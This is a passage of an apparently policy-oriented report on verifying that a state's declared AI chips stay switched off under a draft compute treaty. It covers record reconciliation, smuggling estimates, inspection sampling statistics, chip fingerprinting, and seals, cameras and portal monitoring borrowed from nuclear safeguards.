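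The balance can also be zero when chips are missing. If the host had bought the 20,000 missing chips through a foreign front company, the suppliers' records might show only 106,000 deliveries to the host. Subtracting the 4,000 shipped and 2,000 destroyed would leave the declared 100,000. The method depends on complete receipts, so the verifier also has to examine sales to companies that might be buying for the host.

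### Record errors and diversion

A difference of 20,000 chips may come from a *record error*, where the paperwork is wrong but nobody has taken any chips, or from a *diversion*, where somebody has moved chips to an undeclared place or use. The difference alone does not prove that the host is hiding chips.

Errors in records can be very large. Until April 2026, Epoch AI did not properly subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category for other owners, which inflated its worldwide total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. That error was fifty times the difference in the example, and correcting it did not require locating any chips.

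In the example, suppose the host offers these explanations:

- A server maker still has 7,000 of the chips. The supplier recorded the sale when it delivered them to the server maker.
- Another 3,000 appear twice, because a distributor and a server maker both reported the same delivery.
- The host sold 2,000 to a foreign university before the agreement began.
- It scrapped the remaining 8,000, also before the agreement began.

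Inspectors can check the first three explanations by visiting the server maker, comparing serial numbers in the two delivery reports and asking the university to show its chips. If everything matches, these explanations account for 12,000 of the missing chips.

The scrapped chips are harder to verify because no international body certified destruction at the time. The host may be telling the truth but have no proof. Under the draft, uncertified scrap counts as working chips, so the cautious course is to leave all 8,000 in the balance as unaccounted for. At 40% of peak speed, they could reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than four days.

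Chips in transit when the host submits one register should appear in the next, and discrepancies caused by late paperwork should disappear once the records catch up. Ordinary mistakes should produce some surpluses as well as shortages. A shortage that persists from one update to the next is more suspicious, especially if it involves a single supplier or delivery. But a careful host could disguise a diversion as a series of clerical mistakes, so the verifier should close a case only after seeing the chips or reliable evidence of what happened to them.

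Surpluses need investigation too. If inspectors find 500 chips that are not in the register, the host may have forgotten to record a delivery, or it may have an unrecorded supply that it could use to replace chips it removes later.

### How much the public records cover

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count that traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners. Some of those owners are smaller companies that Epoch AI can name, but it cannot say how many chips each one owns. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

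Concentrated ownership would make the first stage of a reconciliation easier. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, so a verifier with access to their purchasing records could cover most of it.

The public count is less exact than an inventory. Epoch AI combines sales estimates with company statements and media reports. Where it lacks these, it uses general rules, such as assigning all of Google's own chips to Google and all of Huawei's to Chinese customers. The rule for Google will need to change as its partner Broadcom starts selling the chips to outside customers such as Anthropic. Epoch AI also assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, although a treaty verifier might care more about the customer using them.

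Sales figures also include chips that have not yet been installed. Suppliers usually record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server maker. The final buyer can then take weeks or months to put the chips into service. Sales figures exclude unsold stock.

The ownership data do not show which country the chips are in, and an American company may well keep some of its chips abroad. In a separate project, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September that its database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier Epoch AI figure of 15% of chips, so coverage has improved, but more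 than half of the capacity is still outside the database.

### Chips that were sold to one place and went to another

Smuggling into China illustrates why sales records don't always show where a chip is. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A smuggler typically buys the chips through a company in another country and then sends them on to China, so the supplier's records show only a sale to that company.

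The scale is uncertain because the people involved conceal it. The table gives three estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The figures come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which compares its estimates with those of the think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk. Epoch AI's median estimate for the two years combined is 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total AI computing capacity.

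Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. One starts with cases in indictments and press investigations, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced that figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then increased it to account for undetected cases. It assumed that about a quarter of diverted computing power is detected, with a plausible range from 10% to 80%. This assumption draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it is the largest source of uncertainty in this method. The resulting median was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

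The other method starts with the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which gave a median estimate of about 700,000. The data on sellers are thin. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

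The estimates broadly agree, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based part of its market calculation on the CNAS method. Some chips may also appear in both of Epoch AI's calculations. It is more certain that smuggling has been large enough to matter to a verifier, since even the bottom of Epoch AI's range is more than fourteen times the 20,000 chips in the example.

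If only a quarter of diversions are detected, a clean record is weak evidence that a host is honest. Suppose the verifier starts with a 10% suspicion that the host has diverted chips, and an honest host would always have a clean record. A dishonest host would have a clean record 75% of the time, so a clean record lowers the suspicion only to about 8%. Access to suppliers' invoices and serial numbers should improve the detection rate, which would make a clean record stronger evidence.

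The largest alleged case involves employees of the server maker Supermicro. US prosecutors accuse them of sending $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a company that passed them on to China. Prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025. The buyer's address in Supermicro's sales records would therefore have given the wrong country for those chips.

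Governments have started to ask for better tracking of chips after they are sold. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said that the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, to make sure that servers reached the intended data centres and did not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025).

Reported imports exceeded the number of chips found at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. Epoch AI quotes press reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. C4ADS (2026), a study of diverted chips in government and trade records, reports that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China.

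The remaining 50,000 GPUs could have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage, in transit or at another lawful owner's site. Epoch AI's model allows that none of them were diverted. Import records alone cannot show where the chips went, so investigators would have to find them and compare their serial numbers with Nvidia's delivery records.

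## Checking that the declared chips are in the building

The host's register and the suppliers' records could both list 100,000 H100s even if nobody had seen the chips since delivery. To confirm that they are in the dark building, inspectors have to go inside, count them and check that they match the register. The first full check is the *baseline inspection*. Later checks can be lighter because they only have to show that nothing has changed since. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable today but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

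### The baseline inspection, step by step

The 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 eight-chip servers. Someone walking between the racks would see only closed metal cases, so the inspectors have to open some of them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how to inspect data centres that hold exported chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adapts methods from nuclear inspections. Together, their proposals suggest a procedure like this:

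1. Map the racks. The host supplies a floor plan, a rack map and a list of serial numbers before the visit. The inspectors compare the plan with the building and look for rooms that it leaves out.
2. Count the servers. Inspectors at the exits check anything that leaves a room, so that the host cannot show them the same servers twice.
3. Draw a random sample from the register. The inspectors choose the serial numbers, and the host has to produce those chips.
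4. Open the servers that should contain them. The inspectors confirm that each holds eight chips and look for signs of tampering.
5. Read the identifiers. Manufacturers often burn serial numbers into chips in a form that inspectors can read both on the chip and electronically, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs.
6. Power up the sampled chips for a few minutes to show that they work.
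7. Compare the results with the register, investigate any mismatch and write a report.

Inspectors have to draw the sample from the register, because a sample taken from the racks can't reveal that a declared chip is missing. They can also pick a few chips from the racks and look them up in the register, which can reveal chips that the host never listed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes a similar check, in which inspectors catalogue the identifiers they find and match them to the declared inventory.

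A host that cannot produce a chip might claim to have shipped it out the week before. Baker suggests making sites keep chips for a minimum period before sending them on, which would limit that excuse.

In the Supermicro smuggling case, the defendants allegedly replaced the diverted servers with non-working replicas carrying the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, according to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the 2026 indictment. Counting servers and reading labels would therefore not have been enough. One defendant also allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors compare everyone's credentials with a list submitted in advance, examine the stickers for tampering and check that the equipment works.

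Powering up the sampled chips would expose replicas and broken chips, and can also expose older chips with new labels. An A100 has less than a third of an H100's peak speed, so timing a short calculation of known size would reveal the difference. The site's power meter provides another check, because each busy server should add about 8 kilowatts.

The test briefly breaks the rule that the chips stay off, so the agreement has to allow it. Fourteen servers running for ten minutes at 40% of their peak speed would perform about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, only 0.3% of the amount for which the draft treaty requires approval.

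### How many chips to check

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that minimum rate, checking all 100,000 chips in a year would take 100 inspectors, and the IAEA had only about 280 active inspectors in 2021. Checking a random sample can reveal a large shortage with far less work.

Suppose the host declares *N* chips, *D* of them are missing, and the inspectors check *n*. The first chip they draw is present with probability (*N* − *D*)/*N*. If it is, *N* − 1 chips remain to draw from, of which *N* − *D* − 1 are present, and so on. The probability that the inspectors find every chip in their sample, and so miss the shortage, is:

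P(miss) = (*N* − *D*)/*N* × (*N* − *D* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *D* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)

For 95% confidence of finding at least one missing chip, the inspectors need the smallest *n* that brings this down to 5% or less. If the sample is a small part of the stock, every factor is close to 1 − *D*/*N*, which gives a simpler version:

P(miss) ≈ (1 − *D*/*N*)ⁿ

*n* ≈ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *D*/*N*)

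With 20,000 of the 100,000 chips missing, each check has an 80% chance of picking a chip that is present. Thirteen checks would miss the shortage 5.5% of the time (0.8¹³) and fourteen would miss it 4.4% of the time, so the inspectors need fourteen to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

Baker uses the simpler version, which slightly overstates the work because it allows inspectors to draw the same chip twice. IAEA inspectors use another approximation, which Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*, give as:

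*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*))

Here β is the accepted chance of missing the shortage, 0.05 in the example. Each missing chip has a chance of about 1 − *n*/*N* of staying out of the sample, and the shortage goes undetected only if all *D* of them do. Setting (1 − *n*/*N*)ᴰ equal to β and solving for *n* gives the formula. It dates from the early 1990s and is simple enough for a hand-held calculator. It slightly overstates the number of checks needed, giving, for example, 15 instead of 14 when 20,000 chips are missing.

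The table gives the exact sample sizes. Its last column shows how long the missing chips, running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, would take to reach the draft treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ operations.

| Chips missing from 100,000 | Checks for 95% confidence | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20,000 | 14 | 35 hours |
| 1,000 | 298 | 29 days |
| 100 | 2,950 | 10 months |
| 16 | 17,074 | 5 years |

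The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of chips that is missing. Fourteen checks would also be enough for a million declared chips with 200,000 missing. When the share is small, the number of checks needed is roughly three divided by that share, so detecting a shortage half as large takes about twice as many checks.

Inspectors who want to detect as few as 16 missing chips might as well open every server, because sampling saves little effort. If they drew 17,074 chips individually, those chips would be spread over about 9,700 of the 12,500 servers.

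### Choosing the shortage that matters

Nuclear inspectors set their sample sizes by deciding how much missing material would be serious. *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a training guide (Geist, 2017), defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount needed for one nuclear explosive device. In its example, a power plant has 100 fuel assemblies with an average of 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235 in each. The significant quantity for this kind of fuel is 75 kilograms, so the host would have to replace 15 assemblies with dummies to obtain that much. Inspectors who want a 50% chance of detecting the substitution count all 100 assemblies and test five at random.

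The IAEA's detection goals in Geist's guide range from 20% to 90%, depending on the material. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* describes the agency's measure as the probability of finding at least one defective item when enough are defective to yield a significant quantity. A 95% goal for chips would be stricter than any goal in the guide but would take little extra work. With 20,000 chips missing, it would take 14 checks, compared with 11 for a 90% goal.

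There is no agreed significant quantity for AI chips. Judging by the training times in the table, it should depend on how often inspectors can return. If they come once a month, 1,000 missing chips could just reach the training limit between visits, so a sample of about 300 would be a reasonable minimum. At the rate of 1,000 chips a year per inspector, checking that sample would take one inspector less than four months, or a team of ten less than two weeks.

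A 95% detection probability does not mean that a host who passes is 95% likely to be honest. If the verifier initially thinks there is a 10% chance that 20,000 chips are missing, and 14 checks find nothing wrong, that chance falls to about 0.5%. After 298 clean checks, it would be practically zero if the formula's assumptions hold.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes a truly random draw. If the host learned the 14 serial numbers a day early, it could bring back just those 14 chips, so the inspectors should draw the numbers on site. Early notice of the visit matters less at the baseline count, because a host that returns all 20,000 chips for it has put them where the verifier wants them. The verifier then has to make sure they stay there.

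Chips in the same server do not count as separate draws if the host removes whole servers. Suppose the inspectors open two servers at random and check all 16 chips. If a fifth of the servers are missing or fake, there is still a 64% chance that both are genuine. The inspectors need to open 14 servers to reach the confidence level given in the table.

The formula also assumes that the inspectors will recognise every substitute they check. If their test catches only half of the substitutes, the chance that each check exposes the host falls from 20% to 10%, and they need 29 checks. If the test catches none, checking every chip in the building would not expose the host.

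An honest host could also fail an inspection. In Geist's guide, one item that inspectors cannot verify is enough for a failure, and even an honest chip register will contain some errors. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 110 in the 90 days between the treaty's register updates. If the host had not yet recorded those replacements, a sample of 298 chips would have more than a one-in-four chance of including at least one replaced chip.

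A single mismatch should therefore lead to questions and more checks before any accusation. The number of mismatches also matters, because if 20,000 chips were missing, the inspectors would expect about 60 mismatches in a sample of 298.

### Recognising a particular chip

A printed serial number is the quickest identifier to check, and the chip doesn't need to be on. But anyone can copy a number onto a new label or move a label from one chip to another. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for a first screening and attestation for confirmation.

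For attestation, the inspector powers on the chip and sends it a new random number to sign with its secret key. The inspector then uses the manufacturer's records to check that the signature came from the right key. A replica with a convincing sticker would fail this test, as would a recording of an earlier reply, because the number is different each time. The inspector should first disconnect the server from every network, because otherwise a genuine chip somewhere else could supply the signature.

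H100s already contain secret keys. Aarne explains in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that chips can use attestation to prove to outsiders that they are real Nvidia products with current security updates. But he says the technology still lacks the precise standards an international agreement could refer to.

Someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key and use it to make another device impersonate the chip. This is a serious concern when the host is a state that has had the chips for years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that existing chips are probably insecure against the most capable states. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* is more hopeful, because most physical attacks damage a chip in ways that an inspector could see. However, the inspector won't see the damage if the host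 has moved the original chip elsewhere and left a replacement.

The speed test limits what a host can gain from a stolen key. A cheap device with the key can produce the right signature, but it cannot calculate as fast as an H100. A replacement that passes both the signature and speed tests has to be about as powerful as the chip it replaces, so the host would have to leave that computing power in the building. The identity check is still needed because without it the host could show inspectors the same working chips at two sites in turn.

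Attestation also requires trust in the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems facing verification features built into chips. If China were checking chips in the United States, for example, it would rely on the records of Nvidia, an American company.

A *physically unclonable function* uses tiny manufacturing differences between chips in place of a stored key. Two chips of the same design respond slightly differently to the same input, and even the manufacturer cannot deliberately make a second chip with the same responses. Engineers can build a circuit for this purpose into future chips, but for existing H100s, the verifier needs differences that software can measure.

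### An experiment with 24 GPUs

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) developed a program that measures such differences. It makes the processing units inside a GPU race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it. That order varies from one GPU to another, so it can serve as a fingerprint.

The program also takes a number, called a seed, that determines which parts of each unit participate and how long they wait. A different seed produces a different fingerprint from the same GPU. Without the seed, a host could save one correct answer, move the chip and send the saved answer whenever the verifier asked.

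Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s, a newer version of the H100 with more memory. They ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the registered fingerprints and the other two as tests. They then matched each test run to the most similar registered fingerprint from any of the 24 GPUs.

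A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 97.3% to 99.5%. Using the better match from two runs raised accuracy to 100%, with an interval from 98.5% to 100%.

These results are promising, but the trial was small. A stock of 100,000 chips would contain many more near-matches than a group of 24, and Tee and Happel expect to need more fingerprints per chip at larger scales. If the single-run error rate stayed at 1.2%, a sample of 298 genuine chips would produce three or four false mismatches, and inspectors would have to retest those chips. But inspectors only need to check whether a chip matches its own record, which is easier than finding the best match among 100,000 records.

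Tee and Happel have not yet established whether fingerprints remain stable after transport, temperature changes or a power cycle. This matters for chips that may spend months switched off. They also say that others need to try to break the method, since a host might be able to imitate a chip it doesn't have.

Their plan is to record the fingerprints before the manufacturer sells the chips, but the H100s in the example have already been sold. The verifier could record them at the baseline inspection instead. A later match would then show that a chip was the same one recorded at that inspection, but not that the host had originally received it from Nvidia. Eight runs with one seed take less than half a minute, but every chip has to be on, so the best time to record the fingerprints is just before the shutdown.

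| Means of identification | Works without power? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | Yes | Anyone can copy or move a label |
| Attestation key | No | Someone with physical access may extract the key |
| Physically unclonable function | No | A special circuit has to be part of the chip's design |
| Measured fingerprint | No | Evidence comes from a small trial, and resistance to imitation is unproven |

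Inspectors could also take some of the sampled chips apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an auditing framework whose highest level combines destructive testing with short-notice visits and attestation, but the framework's designers consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

### Protecting the host's secrets

A host may fear that inspectors will learn more than the number of chips. Disks in the servers can contain AI models, training data and customers' files. The cabling can reveal how a company builds its clusters, and a military may want to hide how much computing power it has. Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could compromise sensitive information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls access for foreign inspectors a major political obstacle.

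Inspecting the chips while they are off removes much of the risk. A GPU's main memory loses its contents without power, so an inspector cannot copy a model from it. Disks keep their contents, but the host can remove the disks before anyone opens the servers. For the brief powered test, both sides can examine the test software in advance and start the server from a clean disk, so none of the host's own programs run.

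Inspection is also cheaper during a shutdown, because the host loses no computing time. Baker's rough cost estimate for working data centres assumes that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day.

Inspectors learn little from the count that is not already in the register. Handing over the register may be sensitive, but states have made comparable disclosures. Baker notes that nearly all states have agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

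Chemical weapons inspectors deal with the remaining secrets through *managed access*, which lets a host limit what they see without turning them away. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host to remove sensitive papers, log off computers and cover equipment (*shrouding*). A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way. The Convention's challenge inspections are the model for those in the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues. In a data centre, the host could cover network switches and cable labels but leave the server cases and serial numbers visible.

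Shrouding becomes a problem if it hides places where chips should be. Suppose the host closes a room that it says contains 5,000 of the 100,000 chips. All 5,000 could be missing, however many chips inspectors check elsewhere, because inspectors cannot sample any of them. The verifier can accept covers over particular equipment, but it should count chips as unverified if inspectors are not free to select them. The lighter physical access that the draft allows at sensitive sites could create such gaps.

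Some hosts may prefer to send the chips to the inspectors. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes examining them at a neutral site, with storage removed before transport. For exported chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest choosing serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. That deadline works for checking whether chips have left the country, but in a shutdown the host could use that time to fetch a chip from a secret site a few hours away. The delivery would prove that the host still had the chip, but not that it had been in the declared building. To check that as well, inspectors could watch the entrances while staff brought the selected chips out.

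A video tour would let inspectors see inside the building without entering it. Staff would carry a camera through the building while an inspector gave unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular server or holding up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as moderately effective, below an in-person inspection, partly because a host could replace the live video with AI-generated video. A remote inspector also cannot handle a chip or connect test equipment to it, so a video tour is a weak substitute for the baseline inspection.

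## Keeping the chips in place after the count

A count shows where the chips are only while the inspectors are counting. If they find all 100,000 H100s in the dark building on Monday and fly home, the host could move 20,000 of them to another site by Wednesday.

Nuclear inspectors cannot remeasure stores of uranium and plutonium every day, so they rely on *continuity of knowledge*, meaning confidence that nothing has changed since the last full check. If they seal a store after measuring its contents and later find the seal intact, they can still rely on the earlier measurement. For chips, continuity of knowledge depends on *custody*, an unbroken record of where each chip has been and who could reach it.

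Custody has to begin before the count, because a baseline inspection may take days and the host could empty a hall that the inspectors have already finished counting. The verifier therefore needs people or sensors at the exits before anyone opens the first server.

### How quickly 20,000 chips could leave

The 20,000 chips fill 2,500 eight-chip servers. Nvidia's own version weighs about 130 kilograms, so a crew of two would need a lift to get one out of its rack. The time for the whole job is:

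removal time = number of servers × time per server ÷ number of crews

The table uses assumed times per server, because the work depends on the cabling, the cooling and how much care the host takes.

| Crews of two | 10 minutes per server | 30 minutes per server | 60 minutes per server |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 42 hours | 5 days | 10 days |
| 50 | 8 hours | 25 hours | 50 hours |

The servers would weigh about 325 tonnes and need 17 lorries carrying up to 20 tonnes each. Moving them would be conspicuous to anyone watching, but a large company could organise it.

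In the middle case, 50 crews would need 25 hours to remove the servers. If the hidden site is five hours away and has racks, power and more crews ready to install each server as it arrives, the last chips would be in place after about 30 hours. Training up to the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations would take another 35 hours, and returning the servers another 30. The host could break the treaty and have every chip back in its rack in about four days.

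An inspection every 90 days, to match the draft's register updates, would be no obstacle, because the two moves would take less than 3% of that period. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month. Monthly inspections of chips would leave time for almost 19 times the limit, and even a weekly count on a known day would leave time for three times the limit.

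A host that did not intend to return the chips would reach the limit 65 hours after removing the first server. To stop it, the verifier has to learn of the removal and act within that time. The main custody measures each reveal something different, and some take much longer than others.

| Measure | What it can reveal | When the verifier learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain seal | Somebody opened a rack, room or switch | At the next visit |
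| Electronic seal | The same | Within minutes, if connected |
| Camera | Somebody moved equipment | Within minutes, or when somebody reviews the recording |
| Portal monitoring | Equipment is leaving the site | Before it leaves |
| Resident inspectors | Any of these, and the cause of an alarm | Within minutes to hours |
| Unannounced recount | Chips are missing on that day | During the visit |

### Seals on racks, rooms and power feeds

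A security seal is meant to show whether anyone has opened a door, and does not have to keep the door shut. Inspectors typically pass a wire or cable through the door's fastenings and join the ends in a device that nobody should be able to reopen without leaving a trace.

The IAEA uses a seal called COBRA, whose cable contains many optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random. An inspector then shines a light through the cable and photographs the pattern formed by the remaining fibres, which is unique to that seal. On the next visit, the inspector photographs the pattern again and compares the two images. A different pattern means somebody has damaged or replaced the seal.

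Inspectors can tell that a plain seal has been broken only when they look at it, which may be weeks after chips were removed. But if the host takes chips away and returns them before the inspectors come back, the seal should still be broken, even though a count would find nothing missing.

A seal's placement determines what it protects. With four servers to a rack, the building would have 3,125 racks. Sealing each one would show inspectors which racks someone had opened, but checking them all once would add about 13% to the number of seals the IAEA checks in a year. Sealing the hall doors would take only a few dozen seals, though a host that got past one could reach thousands of chips. A seal on an open circuit breaker would show if the host had restored power, but crews could still remove the chips without touching the breaker.

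Older metal seals also had to go back to IAEA headquarters for examination. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a gradual switch to a type that inspectors can check on the spot. The agency is also installing a new electronic seal, which it had deployed at eight facilities in four states. Inspectors can query electronic seals remotely and link them to cameras, so opening one triggers an alarm and a photo.

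Seals have performed poorly in tests. In the 1990s, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, tried to defeat seals by opening and reclosing them without leaving evidence. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* covers 79 types without electronics, some of them in use or under consideration for nuclear safeguards, and the team found quick, low-tech ways to defeat them all. Johnston and Garcia extended the work to 94 types, including electronic ones, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, and again defeated every one.

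Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that the attacks on the seals took between three seconds and two hours, with an average of four minutes. On average, a seal that cost a dollar more took less than one extra second to defeat.

At four minutes each, opening and repairing the seals on the 625 racks that hold 20,000 chips would take 42 hours of work. Fifty crews could finish in 50 minutes, which would barely delay the host. The tests are old and did not include the newest IAEA seals, but a state could practise for months on copies and would have the real seals inside its own building, advantages that the laboratory team lacked.

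Sealing every rack forces the host to defeat many seals without being noticed. If each attack had an independent 1% chance of leaving a mark that inspectors would notice, the chance of all 625 attacks leaving no such mark would be about 0.2%. The protection is weaker if inspectors check only a sample. If they examined 50 randomly chosen racks, they would see about ten that the host had opened, and would have only a 10% chance of noticing anything. The attacks also might not be independent. A host that had perfected its method might succeed every time, and the number of seals would then hardly matter.

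Still, the Los Alamos team thought minor, cheap changes could greatly improve many of the seals. For a chip store, it is sensible to combine seals with some way of watching them.

### Cameras and laser curtains

A camera can show the removal itself, including how many servers left a rack and where the crew took them. If it transmits its images, the verifier can learn of a removal while most of the chips are still in the building, rather than at the next visit, as with a camera that only stores them.

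The IAEA has long experience with seals and cameras. In 2025, it maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other field checks, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA reported similar numbers for 2023, with 1,376 cameras and 26,000 seals.

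Reviewing the images takes inspectors a lot of time, and the agency has begun to use machine learning to pick out relevant frames. By mid-2025, it had authorised the method at seven facilities in Canada. The task should be easier in a hall of switched-off servers, where almost nothing should move. The cameras would need their own lighting and batteries, because the agreement requires the host to cut the building's power, which could otherwise blind them.

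At some stores, the IAEA uses a *laser curtain*, which detects anything that crosses a boundary around the stored material. The agency presents it as an efficient alternative to sealing each container, and had installed curtains at five facilities by the end of 2024. In a data centre, one curtain across the end of an aisle could replace dozens of rack seals. It would raise an alarm when somebody entered, but inspectors would still need a camera to see what the person did.

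Ordinary breakdowns are rare. The IAEA's digital cameras, electronic seals and other unattended systems exceeded 99.9% availability in the year to June 2025, which the agency credits to spare components and preventive maintenance. It calculates availability from the number of failures per use, so the figure does not show how long a typical gap lasts.

According to the agency's report, remote monitoring, cameras and seals also helped to maintain continuity of knowledge in Ukraine, where the war restricted inspectors' access to nuclear sites.

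None of this helps if the host switches the equipment off, and a state can do that to any camera on its territory. In September 2026, CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026) reported that the IAEA was asking the United Nations to hold Iran accountable for failing to comply with its safeguards. If a camera is disabled, the verifier at least knows that something is wrong, but a forged video feed would give no such warning. Cameras should therefore sign their images with a secret key, and inspectors should check the cameras for tampering.

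Seals and cameras are most useful together when they fail for different reasons. The IAEA recently approved a dual system of containment and surveillance at a dry storage site in Brazil. Such systems are designed so that a single fault or trick should not defeat both layers. If a seal had a 50% chance of missing an intrusion and a camera had a 10% chance, both would miss it 5% of the time, provided the failures were independent. The combined risk would be higher if a power cut could disable both an electronic seal and its camera.

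### Portal monitoring at a missile factory

Portal monitoring means checking everything that leaves a site, so inspectors don't have to watch each object inside. The best-known example comes from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of land-based missiles.

The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and was still assembling a permitted one, the SS-25. The two had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. Their second stages clearly differed in length, measuring 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25. American inspectors had to make sure no SS-20 left the plant inside an SS-25 canister.

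*INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes the arrangement. Up to 30 American inspectors lived at Votkinsk and could monitor the plant's exits around the clock for up to 13 years, but could not go inside. They could weigh and measure railcars large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, and use an imaging device to measure the missile inside. Eight times a year, they could also choose a missile and have its canister opened. Soviet inspectors had similar rights to stop, weigh and measure large vehicles at a former rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah.

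*Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* recounts that on their first day the Americans began patrolling the plant's 4.7-kilometre perimeter and monitoring every road vehicle and railcar that came out. The routine was laborious, with a duty officer and three inspectors on each shift and inspectors working in pairs. The patrols were needed because the host could otherwise avoid the checks at the gate by taking things over the fence.

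The scanner was ready in early 1990, but Soviet officials objected to its data storage, operating procedures and X-ray safety. On 1 March, they refused to let the Americans scan a departing railcar, which then sat under observation for more than a week. On 9 March, Soviet officials moved that car and two others out without scans, and the US secretary of state protested. The Americans opened one canister and inspected the other cars by hand. Scanning began before the end of March, after experts from both countries met at the plant.

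Encouragingly, the inspectors knew at once that they had lost a check, and they could fall back on others. But the dispute also shows that a host can delay a measure it has already accepted by arguing about the details. An agreement on chips should settle the scanner's settings, data storage and safety rules before the shutdown, and specify what happens to a vehicle while the two sides disagree.

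### Why chips are harder to guard than missiles

The INF inspectors could ignore anything too small to hold a missile, and the later START treaty on long-range weapons used the same principle. An annex to START, the U.S. Department of State's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, required the host to give inspectors at least 30 minutes' warning of any covered object or vehicle large enough to contain a monitored item. A similar rule for H100s would have to cover backpacks.

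A host could take the servers apart indoors and send out only the modules that carry the chips. If 100 staff each took out four modules a day, they would remove all 20,000 in 50 days. Searching lorries would not reveal this, so inspectors would have to search bags, toolboxes and rubbish as well. They could do much of this searching with airport-style X-ray machines.

An employee might also steal chips to sell, since four modules would be worth about $120,000 at 2025 prices. The verifier could then find chips missing even though the government had kept its promise, and would have to recover them before a buyer put them to use.

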